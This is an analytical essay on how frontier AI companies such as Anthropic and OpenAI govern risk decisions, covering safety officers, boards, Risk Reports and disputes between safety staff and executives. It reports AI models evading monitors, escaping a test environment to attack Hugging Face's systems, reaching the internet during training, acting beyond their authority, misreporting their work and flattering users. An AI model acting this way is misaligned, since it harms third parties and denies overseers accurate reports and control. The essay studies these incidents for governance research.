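The RSO's signature is some protection, though the policy doesn't specify who appoints the RSO, who can dismiss them, or what happens if they and the chief executive disagree. An EU bank, by contrast, can't remove its head of risk without the approval of the directors who oversee its executives. The RSO also has many duties. They approve decisions about developing and releasing models, interpret the policy, propose changes to it, check major contracts against it, make sure the safety work has enough resources,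 and receive reports of violations.

The internal feedback is probably the better protection. If the experts thought someone had pushed their estimate down, they could write this in the feedback, and the board and the LTBT should then see it without having to ask. At least 200 employees also receive the full report, and most other staff get a version with very few redactions, so many informed people would see a misleading figure. Before July 2026, Anthropic shared the full text with all staff who had ordinary clearance. It restricted access because the company was growing and some of the information was highly sensitive.

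However, the board and the LTBT normally receive all this after the chief executive and the RSO have decided. Similarly, a rule that sent the Thiokol engineers' objections to NASA's senior managers the day after Challenger launched would not have helped the engineers stop the launch.

When Anthropic publicly releases a model between Risk Reports that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. For a model it uses only internally, it must do so within 30 days of determining that the model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. The RSO must approve the relevant decisions, but the policy requires Anthropic to collect internal feedback and send it to the board only for the regular Risk Reports. A chief executive might therefore release a powerful model weeks before the board sees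 what staff thought of the risk.

### When Anthropic needs outside agreement

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve a Risk Report when "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous, plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Every company can make this argument about the others, so it makes sense to require more than the chief executive's approval. The rule's weak point is that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approve the report, presumably decide first whether the argument's role is "major".

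Anthropic must commission an outside review if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is so heavily redacted that an outside researcher couldn't judge its conclusions. The RSO, the chief executive, the board or the LTBT can each declare that the redactions are this extensive. But a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automated research. Since April 2026, the LTBT has also been able to request a review of any Risk Report, whether or not Anthropic has reached that conclusion.

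Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) must approve the company's choice of reviewers. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there. They see almost everything and publish their own assessment, including any disagreement with the company. These rules address much of the usual problem of developers choosing, and sometimes silencing, their own auditors. The review still comes late, because the reviewers may receive the report up to a week after the board and the LTBT do, and then have 30 days to comment.

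Staff who think Anthropic has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy can raise it, anonymously or not, with the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) or with at least one executive who doesn't work under the RSO. The company promises to investigate and to protect staff who report from retaliation. It tells the board about all such reports every quarter, including those it rejects, and notifies the board promptly if it confirms a breach that involves a serious safety risk. Rules that Anthropic (2026) published in March also let employees ask informally whether something might be a violation.

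If a report concerns the RSO's conduct, at least one board member must receive it. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no matching rule for a report about the chief executive, who is presumably the boss of the executives receiving it. These channels are also for breaches, so an engineer who thinks the chief executive followed every step but approved a figure that was far too low has nothing to report through them and would have to rely on the internal feedback. OpenAI's channel is a little wider, since its employees can raise concerns about how the company carries out its framework as well as about violations.

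Anthropic has reported some of its own breaches. In 2024 it found that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk, and extended the interval between tests to six months because rushed tests were worse. Anthropic therefore both judged how much its own lapses mattered and relaxed the rule it had broken, though its decisions may well have been right, and few companies publish their breaches. It now promises a third-party review about once a year of whether it followed its procedures, but not of whether its risk estimates were sound.

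The table compares the two companies' rules.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who estimates the risk | Staff run tests, and the SAG assesses the model's abilities and the residual risk | Internal experts draft the Risk Report, and the chief executive and RSO judge whether it is adequate |
| Who appoints them | The chief executive or a delegate appoints the SAG and its chair | The policy has no rule on this |
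| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and RSO, plus the board and LTBT if marginal risk plays a major role |
| Who can reverse the decision | The board | The policy gives nobody this power, though the board keeps its ordinary authority over the company |
| Who learns of dissent | Employees can ask for a summary of the SAG's recommendation, and the SSC can demand reports | The board and LTBT receive the internal feedback, and the board gets quarterly updates on reported breaches |
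| Who can change the rules | The chief executive or a delegate, after advice from the SAG | The board, after consulting the LTBT, on a proposal from the chief executive and RSO |

OpenAI keeps the estimate further from the chief executive, while Anthropic gives its board more information and more control over the thresholds. A company could combine these features by leaving the estimate with its experts, as OpenAI does, and automatically sending their objections to the board, as Anthropic does, but before the decision rather than after it.

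### How the frameworks score

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have also published frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by researchers at SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025, including those of these three companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. The researchers adapted 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave some more weight than others. They scored each framework on every criterion and published a quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each score.

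Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The median for governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, was 20%, while a company that copied the best existing practice on every governance criterion would have scored 75%. This gap was wider than in any other part of the study. That is not very surprising, since companies already know how to appoint a risk officer or an auditor, whereas some of the risks from AI can't yet be measured.

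The researchers looked for an executive specifically responsible for risk. Only Anthropic's framework described such a job in detail, and it scored 75%. G42, Cohere and Microsoft mentioned something similar and scored 25% each. The researchers found no such role in the frameworks of the other eight companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and OpenAI. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal audit, the unit that checks a company's risk management and reports to the board.

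The researchers also found that the frameworks often leave it unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto, and tend to use phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important steps such as pausing development. No company scored above 25% for defining how much risk it was willing to accept. Without a written limit, it is difficult to tell whether a chief executive has overridden an estimate.

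The scores measure whether companies have made written commitments, not how good those commitments are or what the companies do in practice. Anthropic's 75%, for instance, reflects its description of the RSO's job, not whether an RSO could stand up to the chief executive. The researchers acknowledge that the scoring involved subjective judgement. OpenAI got no credit for a risk executive, although its SAG does some of the same work. The criteria come from a risk-management model that one of the study's authors helped develop, so a company with a different but workable design might score badly. The study came out before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026.

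### Reasons not to declare a threshold crossed

Under Anthropic's old policy, crossing a capability threshold could oblige the company to build very expensive safeguards, or to pause if it couldn't. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic changed this partly because it gave the company a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, which could mislead everyone about the risk.

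This can happen without anyone lying. Suppose that a model's test results are ambiguous and the evaluators think it has probably crossed a threshold. They will probably declare it if that means writing another report. But if it means stopping development for six months, many people in the company will raise reasonable questions about the tests that they would not have raised otherwise.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter to a board. Suppose that half of all borderline models have really crossed a threshold, and that a company never declares a crossing by mistake. When the consequences are cheap, it declares 90% of the real crossings. When they are expensive, it declares only 40%. The chance that a model has crossed the threshold even though the company told its board that it hadn't is then:

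Cheap consequences: (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%

Expensive consequences: (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) ≈ 38%

A stricter rule can therefore leave the board with worse information about the models it most needs to know about. But under a rule with light consequences, the board may learn that a model is dangerous without anyone having to do much about it.

Anthropic's handling of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 fits the argument fairly well. If the company had decided that the model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, it would have had to write an "affirmative case", an argument identifying the main risks from a misaligned model and explaining how the company had dealt with them. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, and two weeks after announcing this, it abolished the threshold. Its sabotage report on the model included some of what an affirmative case would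 have covered, so the company didn't simply use the decision to avoid the work. But outsiders still can't tell whether what crossing the threshold would have required influenced the decision.

The new threshold for automated research is much higher. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts it as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, or looks set to, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling means making two years of normal progress in one year. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to using nine times as much computing power, a year at double speed is equivalent to using 81 times as much (9 × 9).

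In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that its threshold requires AI progress to speed up compared with the past, not just compared with what it would be without AI. Suppose that other sources of progress dry up, so that a year without AI's help would bring only a threefold gain, and AI raises this back to the earlier ninefold. AI would have doubled the speed of progress, since 3 × 3 = 9, but the pace would be the same as before, so the model wouldn't cross the threshold on this test. Anthropic reasons that the two effects might continue to cancel out, and it wants the threshold to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. The position is coherent, but this was the third time in five months that the company had revised the threshold, and each revision makes it harder for outsiders to compare one verdict with the next.

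The rewrite hasn't removed the incentive, because crossing the new threshold still has consequences. It can trigger the outside review. It also commits Anthropic to delaying development as needed to make a strong case for safety, if the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. The chief executive and the RSO would help judge whether either condition applied.

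OpenAI's conduct is some evidence against the argument. Its framework requires the company to stop developing a model that reaches a Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and it told the public eleven days later. It had already paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, and it estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model.

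So a company will sometimes declare that it has crossed a threshold even when doing so is expensive. But Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks, which would have been hard to explain away. OpenAI was also under close scrutiny after the Hugging Face incident, which probably made it riskier to stay silent. How much AI speeds up research is much more open to doubt, so the incentive not to declare a threshold crossed should have the most effect there.

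OpenAI's final declaration that Astra was Critical held the company back less than the early warning had. When OpenAI confirmed the rating, it also announced that the safeguards were good enough for release, and it released the model two days later. In 2025 the company had expected to update its framework before any model reached that level, but it seems to have released Astra under the old one.

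OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was harder to monitor than the previous model and sometimes succeeded in avoiding the company's monitors when testers pushed it to. But neither the August nor the September announcement mentions the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or identifies the person who accepted the remaining risk, so readers can't tell whether the chief executive followed or rejected the group's recommendation.

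### GovAI's assessment of the rewrite

Anthropic rewrote its policy mainly because it saw little sense in holding back while competitors didn't. It moved its most demanding safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow on its own. It kept its existing safeguards and added the Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals.

Williams and Freund disliked this at first, mostly because Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. Breaking that promise would have drawn attention from the public and perhaps regulators, but admitting to a high risk in a report and justifying going ahead probably won't. They also worried that other companies would weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

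Williams and Freund became more positive after comparing Anthropic's options. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, but they thought this unlikely. It could also have used the old policy's escape clause, which allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. That would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its own models added little risk, even if they added a lot. Williams and Freund preferred the third option, dropping the promise and explaining why, because they thought openness about the limits was better than a commitment the company wouldn't keep.

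Their argument is persuasive about honesty, but it gives the chief executive more discretion. In November 2026, Dario Amodei postponed the training of Anthropic's next model, which showed that the company can still slow down without the old promise, but he could have used the same discretion to continue.

Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic still largely evaluates itself, since it sets the safety goals, judges its progress towards them and decides what to redact. They suggest it could have promised a minimum level of staff or spending for those goals, or required the board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of capability. The second would involve the board before the decision. Someone would still have to determine that a model had reached that level, and a chief executive who didn't want to ask the board would have a reason to conclude that it hadn't.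 But asking a board is far less of a burden than a six-month pause, so the temptation should be smaller.

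## What has happened when safety staff and leaders of AI companies disagreed?

The public record of disputes inside AI companies is much less detailed than the record of the Challenger or Titan disasters. Most of it comes from former employees, reporters and the companies' own announcements. These sources usually show what staff thought and what the company did, but rarely who made the decision.

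### Google's review of Bard

The most direct report of someone rewriting a risk assessment concerns Google. In April 2023 The New York Times reported that two of the company's reviewers had recommended blocking the release of Bard, its competitor to ChatGPT. Two people familiar with the process told the newspaper that the director of the reviewers' team removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Google released Bard in March 2023.

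The director replied that reviewers weren't supposed to say whether an experiment should go ahead, and that the edits had corrected wrong assumptions and listed more risks. The director also told Bloomberg that a group of senior leaders had decided to launch.

This defence is partly sound, because leaders had to decide whether to release Bard, and removing a recommendation needn't change the risk estimate. Lowering the stated severity would change it, and the two accounts conflict on that point. If the newspaper's sources are right, the senior leaders read an assessment that its authors no longer agreed with, and might not have known this. An insurer in that position would have had to show its regulator both the actuary's figure and its own.

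### Less time to test

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. In July, The Washington Post reported that some safety staff had felt pressured to rush their tests to meet a launch date that leaders had chosen, and that the company had sent out launch party invitations before it knew the results. The Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, did its tests in one week. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The short timetable is well established, but the claim that it made the assessment unsound rests on unnamed employees' accounts.

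The complaint came up again the next year. According to Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, the *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's practices remained "really rigorous" and suggested the description was unfair.

A pass on a weaker test justifies a much smaller cut in the risk estimate, so a leader who shortens the tests but gives a pass the same weight as before is indirectly lowering the estimate. Faster testing isn't always weaker, since the company may have automated the work, and even a rushed test can give the right answer.

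Companies have also released models without the safety reports that would let outsiders check the testing. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying the model was not a frontier model. OpenAI had promised such reports only for frontier models, so whether it owed one depended on how it defined the term. It had released Deep Research, a web-searching tool, weeks before publishing a safety report that classed the tool as a frontier model. Google had yet to publish a report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the most capable models available, and Fortune reported that this broke promises the company had made to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. Obsolete doesn't report that safety staff objected to any of these releases.

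### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company decided to release an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. Before such updates, OpenAI ran automated tests and an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users to see how it compared with the old one. Experienced model designers also spent time talking to the new version, in sessions OpenAI called "vibe checks".

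OpenAI's new version of GPT-4o did well in automated tests and users liked it, but some of the designers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had not identified the problem as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the company had no pre-release test for it. The company relied on the favourable results and finished releasing the update on 25 April.

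By Sunday, two days later, OpenAI could see that the model was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It has since described the release as "the wrong call", without naming the person who made the decision.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B tests over the vibe checks. That seems right, and the test results were an especially poor reason to dismiss those checks. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test also measured what users liked, so a model that flattered people would do well on both.

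Suppose the designers' unease justified a 30% suspicion that something was seriously wrong. Suppose also that a flattering model would pass the A/B test 95% of the time and a sound one 90% of the time. The suspicion after a pass would then be:

Odds before the test: 0.30 / 0.70 ≈ 0.43

Odds after a pass: 0.43 × (0.95 / 0.90) ≈ 0.45, or about 31%

On these made-up figures, the good result gave OpenAI no reason to worry less. It counted against the designers only because they had no number of their own to support their objection. Boisjoly couldn't quantify his concern either the night before Challenger's launch, though his warning was far more specific than theirs.

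The designers' doubts probably wouldn't have led anyone directly to the fault. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode quotes one OpenAI model designer as saying the update went out with a system message (the model's standing instructions) that had unintended effects. The head of model behaviour said the company had not used user feedback with enough nuance. Delaying the update would have given staff time to find such problems before the public did.

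OpenAI changed its process afterwards. The tests that could block a launch had mostly covered harm from deliberate misuse. OpenAI had used its tests for faults such as deception more to track progress than to block releases. It promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, sometimes offer new versions to volunteers first, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

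These changes give the designers' judgement more weight. But OpenAI didn't say how strong the designers' doubts must be to stop a launch, or who may launch despite them.

### When the cautious side prevailed

Leaders have also delayed models for safety reasons. In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company would postpone an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, to do more safety tests and review high-risk areas. It was the model's second delay, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025). The case for waiting was stronger than with the flattering version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI could withdraw within days, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has also formally asked for delays.

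OpenAI also acted on a cautious reading of the tests in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, even though it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Days before OpenAI gave details of its pause on 18 August, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's models had also gained access to other organisations' systems during tests. The two companies may have faced different risks, and their public disagreement is little evidence of whether Anthropic's safety staff agreed with its leaders. Anthropic later delayed the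 training of new models by six weeks and said it had made that decision independently of any security incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

The clearest example of safety findings stopping a product is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the safety team found the model sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission, used outside tools when it was unsafe to do so, and failed to tell users accurately what it had and hadn't done. But it was less likely than earlier models to give up when a task became difficult. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told CBS News that there was a trade-off between keeping a model within its authority and stopping it from being lazy.

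Jain explained the decision in public, but OpenAI has not said who made it. The *Preparedness Framework* would leave the decision to the chief executive or a delegate, but it does not cover faults in obedience and honesty, like those in GPT-6.1 Astra. Those faults fit better under OpenAI's promise, made after the GPT-4o update, that deception and unreliability could block a launch.

The standard is also unclear. Jain said that OpenAI has an "extremely high bar" for safety and alignment, and that the model "didn't quite meet" it. An outsider can't tell from those words what score the model needed or how far it fell short.

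In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra after holding back GPT-6.1, partly because that model reported its work poorly. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) puts the gap at nearly two months and notes that the release came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews the companies' safety reports, quotes OpenAI's findings that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work.

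OpenAI may have applied the same standard both times. The new model could have been much better than GPT-6.1 at staying within its authority, and leaving out an obstacle is usually less serious than lying about the work. But a company that wanted to relax its standard after a costly delay could describe the result in the same words, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision, which came the day before its annual developer event and led some users to say they would switch to Anthropic. But OpenAI apparently made the decision alone, and he finds this worrying because the company has strong financial reasons to decide the other way next time. He also points out that the version already on sale, GPT-6 Astra, posed significant risks. The UK's AI Security Institute had just found that it carried out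 unsanctioned attacks in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

### Moving the people who make the estimates

TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) gives two accounts of what happened to OpenAI's Preparedness team in July 2026. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team and given its work on areas such as biology and cyberattacks to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team, and that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Jain. Both accounts have separate people handling separate dangers, but they differ on whether a Preparedness team still exists. OpenAI has not said who decided on the change.

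Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the team for about five months, stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of self-improving AI. TNW found no sign that anyone had lost their job.

A reorganisation like this can matter as much as overruling an estimate. If a leader overrules a 5% estimate, the original stays in the files, where a board or an investigator may find it. But moving the estimators can change every later estimate, and no document will show what the old team would have written. Their replacements may have less experience, or may work for managers whose bonuses depend on the release, so they may give lower figures even if they are honest.

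Dividing the work can also hide a risk that everyone has estimated correctly. Suppose a company forbids the release of any model with more than a 1% chance of causing a severe harm. Three teams estimate the chance at 0.4% each, for biology, cyberattacks and AI research. Every team reports a figure below the limit, but if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one severe harm is:

1 − 0.996³ ≈ 1.2%

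Someone has to combine the figures and have the standing to object to the result. At OpenAI, Jain could combine them, since all three leaders report to the same person, and so could the Safety Advisory Group.

There is a reasonable case for spreading the work out. TNW notes that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings and forget them, and may be far from the engineers who understand the model. Many security departments have moved their specialists into product teams for this reason. The August pause also came after the reorganisation, so OpenAI could still act on an unwelcome finding without the old structure.

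The frequent changes of Preparedness head at OpenAI are harder to defend. OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry from the post to work on AI reasoning in July 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left it about eight months later. OpenAI announced neither change. Candela described his move as a return to hands-on work, so it would be unfair to assume that anyone pushed him out. But a former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry was at one point the only person in a safety role there with any real power. A head of risk who stays less than a year has little time to gain that kind of standing or to learn which of the team's past estimates were wrong.

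A company can also weaken a safety team by limiting its resources. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. Jan Leike, one of the team's two heads, resigned in May 2024, complaining that his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI then dissolved the team. Fortune later reported that the team had never received the promised share.

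Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, concludes from this and other resignations that the company had stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. He argues that researchers who feared AI would be unlikely to leave the leading AI company if they could still do useful safety work there. This is somewhat persuasive, especially because the departures came only months after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman. But Leike could be right that OpenAI broke its promise even if Salib is wrong about why. Research teams nearly always want more computing power, and leaders may have doubted that this team would use it well. Superalignment also did long-term research, so disbanding it didn't remove an estimate of any particular model's risk.

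### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software for other developers. The published timeline points to a mistake by staff rather than to executives ignoring engineers' warnings.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, has assembled a timeline of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. In May, a team at OpenAI noticed the models behaving unusually but didn't understand the significance. On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity linked it to a particular evaluation and advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required." On 4 July, the models' activity crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. About 700 AI agents then took part in the attack on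 Hugging Face. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, by which time Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to the police.

The staff closest to the problem judged that the evaluation could continue, and nobody has shown that a leader overruled or pressured them. A rule that protected staff judgement from the chief executive would have protected a judgement that turned out to be wrong. Their advice may look worse now than it did in June, when they couldn't know what the models would do next.

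Leaders may still share the blame. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI could have foreseen and avoided the incident. OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitors of the models' written reasoning did not run on these evaluations. Two employees had reportedly warned about monitoring while release deadlines took priority. The responders might have given different advice if they had seen more. One employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". If most of those ended harmlessly, staff may have come to regard them as normal, as Vaughan found NASA's engineers did with damaged O-rings. The public record doesn't show whether the SSC knew about the earlier problems.

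OpenAI has since changed what happens when staff are unsure. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the new procedure for alerts that suggest a model has crossed a critical security boundary. The safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June the responders apparently needed a reason to stop. Pausing would now be the default, both for engineers who are optimistic about the risk and for executives who are impatient to continue.

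The procedure was soon tested when, on 20 September, a model in training reached a public chatbot although it was supposed to have no internet access. According to Mint, the monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but about two and a half hours passed before the training run stopped. Staff may have spent some of that time working out what had happened, but the 30-minute limit is meant to make them pause the run first. OpenAI then halted training, evaluations and the use of tools by its most capable models until it had taken further precautions.

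### Which of these were overrides?

None of these cases shows a chief executive of an AI company replacing an engineer's estimate. Several resemble one of the four forms of override, but none has enough evidence to establish whether an override occurred.

| Case | Nearest form | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard, 2023 | Replacing the estimate | The assessment before and after the director's edits |
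| GPT-4o launch, 2024 | Shaping the inputs | Whether leaders knew that the short timetable weakened the tests |
| GPT-4.1 without a safety report, 2025 | Moving the threshold | Whether staff thought it was a frontier model |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Reversing the burden of proof | Whether the designers wanted to stop the launch, and who decided against them |
| Preparedness reorganisation, 2026 | Shaping the inputs | Whether later estimates changed because different people made them |

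The GPT-4o update fits its category loosely, because the designers had a feeling that something was wrong but had not estimated a risk. The decision-makers considered that feeling and misjudged it.

Three of the cases fit none of the forms. Altman's delay of the open-weight model and the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra were both cautious, and nothing suggests that either went against the safety staff. In the Hugging Face incident, the estimate itself was wrong.

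Such cases are a poor basis for estimating how often overrides happen or how often they end badly, because outsiders mostly hear about a dispute when something goes wrong or someone resigns. Suppose leaders override 100 estimates and 5 of the releases cause serious harm. If reporters uncover all 5 but only about 10 of the 95 that ended well, the public would know of 15 overrides, a third of which caused harm, when the true share was 5%. Executives who rightly overruled an overcautious team would get almost no credit, because hardly anyone would know about it.

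The record also leaves out cases where staff soften an estimate before anyone objects. An evaluator who believes a risk is 5% but expects trouble over it might write "low" in the first draft. If the chief executive then accepts the assessment, the files show no disagreement. Even people inside the company may not notice. One former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was so divided up that they could never really tell what the company had promised or whether it had kept those promises.

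Delays for safety are easier to see, since customers notice when a product doesn't arrive and the company has good reason to explain that it was being careful. Companies also differ in how much outsiders can learn about them. OpenAI has published an account of its own mistake with GPT-4o, many of its former safety staff have spoken publicly, and one of its directors has testified in court about its safety decisions. That is probably part of why OpenAI appears in so many of these stories, and a company that appears in few of them may only be better at keeping its disagreements private.

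## Can a board stop the chief executive of an AI company?

A chief executive who releases a model against the advice of safety staff still answers to a board of directors. To stop the release, the board needs the legal power to overrule or dismiss the chief executive, information that doesn't come through the chief executive, and enough time and expertise to understand it. It also has to withstand pressure from staff and investors, who may take the chief executive's side. OceanGate's directors knew little beyond what its chief executive, Stockton Rush, told them. OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but agreed within five days to take him back, and three of the four who had voted against him lost their seats.

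### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the business that sold ChatGPT. The directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and investors could not elect them, so few boards have had more legal power over a chief executive. The board's six members were the chief executive, Sam Altman; his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

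On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, gave no examples, and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Investors and senior staff pressed for Altman's return over the weekend. Fortune (2026) reports that Murati replied "Sam this is very bad" when Altman texted her during his brief absence to ask whether things were moving "directionally good or bad."

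On Sunday night the directors hired Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch, to replace Murati. By Monday, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered to employ Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them. Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave. Sutskever signed the employees' letter and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and two new directors joined.

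### What the directors had been told

Toner said on a TED podcast in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so the directors couldn't tell how well those processes were working. She also said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, the deployment of GPT-4 in India was another warning sign for the board. Employees, including Sutskever and Murati, had also complained about how Altman managed people.

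More specific evidence emerged in the spring of 2026, at the trial of a lawsuit by Elon Musk, another OpenAI co-founder. OpenAI had a deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed risky releases. Murati testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through this group. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reports that she said his statement was false.

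If Murati is right, this is the closest the public record comes to showing the chief executive of an AI company interfering with a risk assessment. Altman wouldn't have changed anyone's estimate, but the reviewers would have made no estimate for a model that skipped their review. Murati could check Altman's claim by asking the lawyers, but a director would first have had to learn that he had made it, and the people best placed to tell the board all worked for him.

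Altman's side also has evidence. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed his dismissal for OpenAI's new board. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or security, and Altman's conduct had not required his removal. He then rejoined the board. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) notes that Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility. The jury found against Musk on 18 May. But his suit accused OpenAI and its leaders of betraying the nonprofit mission, so the verdict doesn't establish who was telling the truth about the safety review.

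WilmerHale and the former directors could both be right. Directors can stop trusting what a chief executive tells them about safety reviews without believing that any particular product is dangerous. They would still have a serious problem, because without reliable information they couldn't tell whether the chief executive had overridden a risk estimate.

### Why the directors lost

The directors told almost nobody about their plan to remove Altman because, as Toner later explained, they expected him to do everything he could to stop them if he found out. Secrecy let them complete the vote, but it left no senior manager or investor ready to defend the decision the next morning. The directors then refused to give details, so employees had to decide whether to support Altman, whom they knew, without being able to assess the accusation against him.

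Employees also had money at stake. Many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and their shares would be worth far less if their colleagues left. So once most of the staff had signed the letter, even an employee who agreed with the board had good reason to sign. Murati had criticised Altman, but Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review* reports that she supported his return because she thought the company was at catastrophic risk of falling apart.

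Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School call the general danger here the "Ben & Jerry's risk". When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted an independent board that could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Gioino reports that Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion in the months after. Unilever then gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream there, which the board had tried to prevent.

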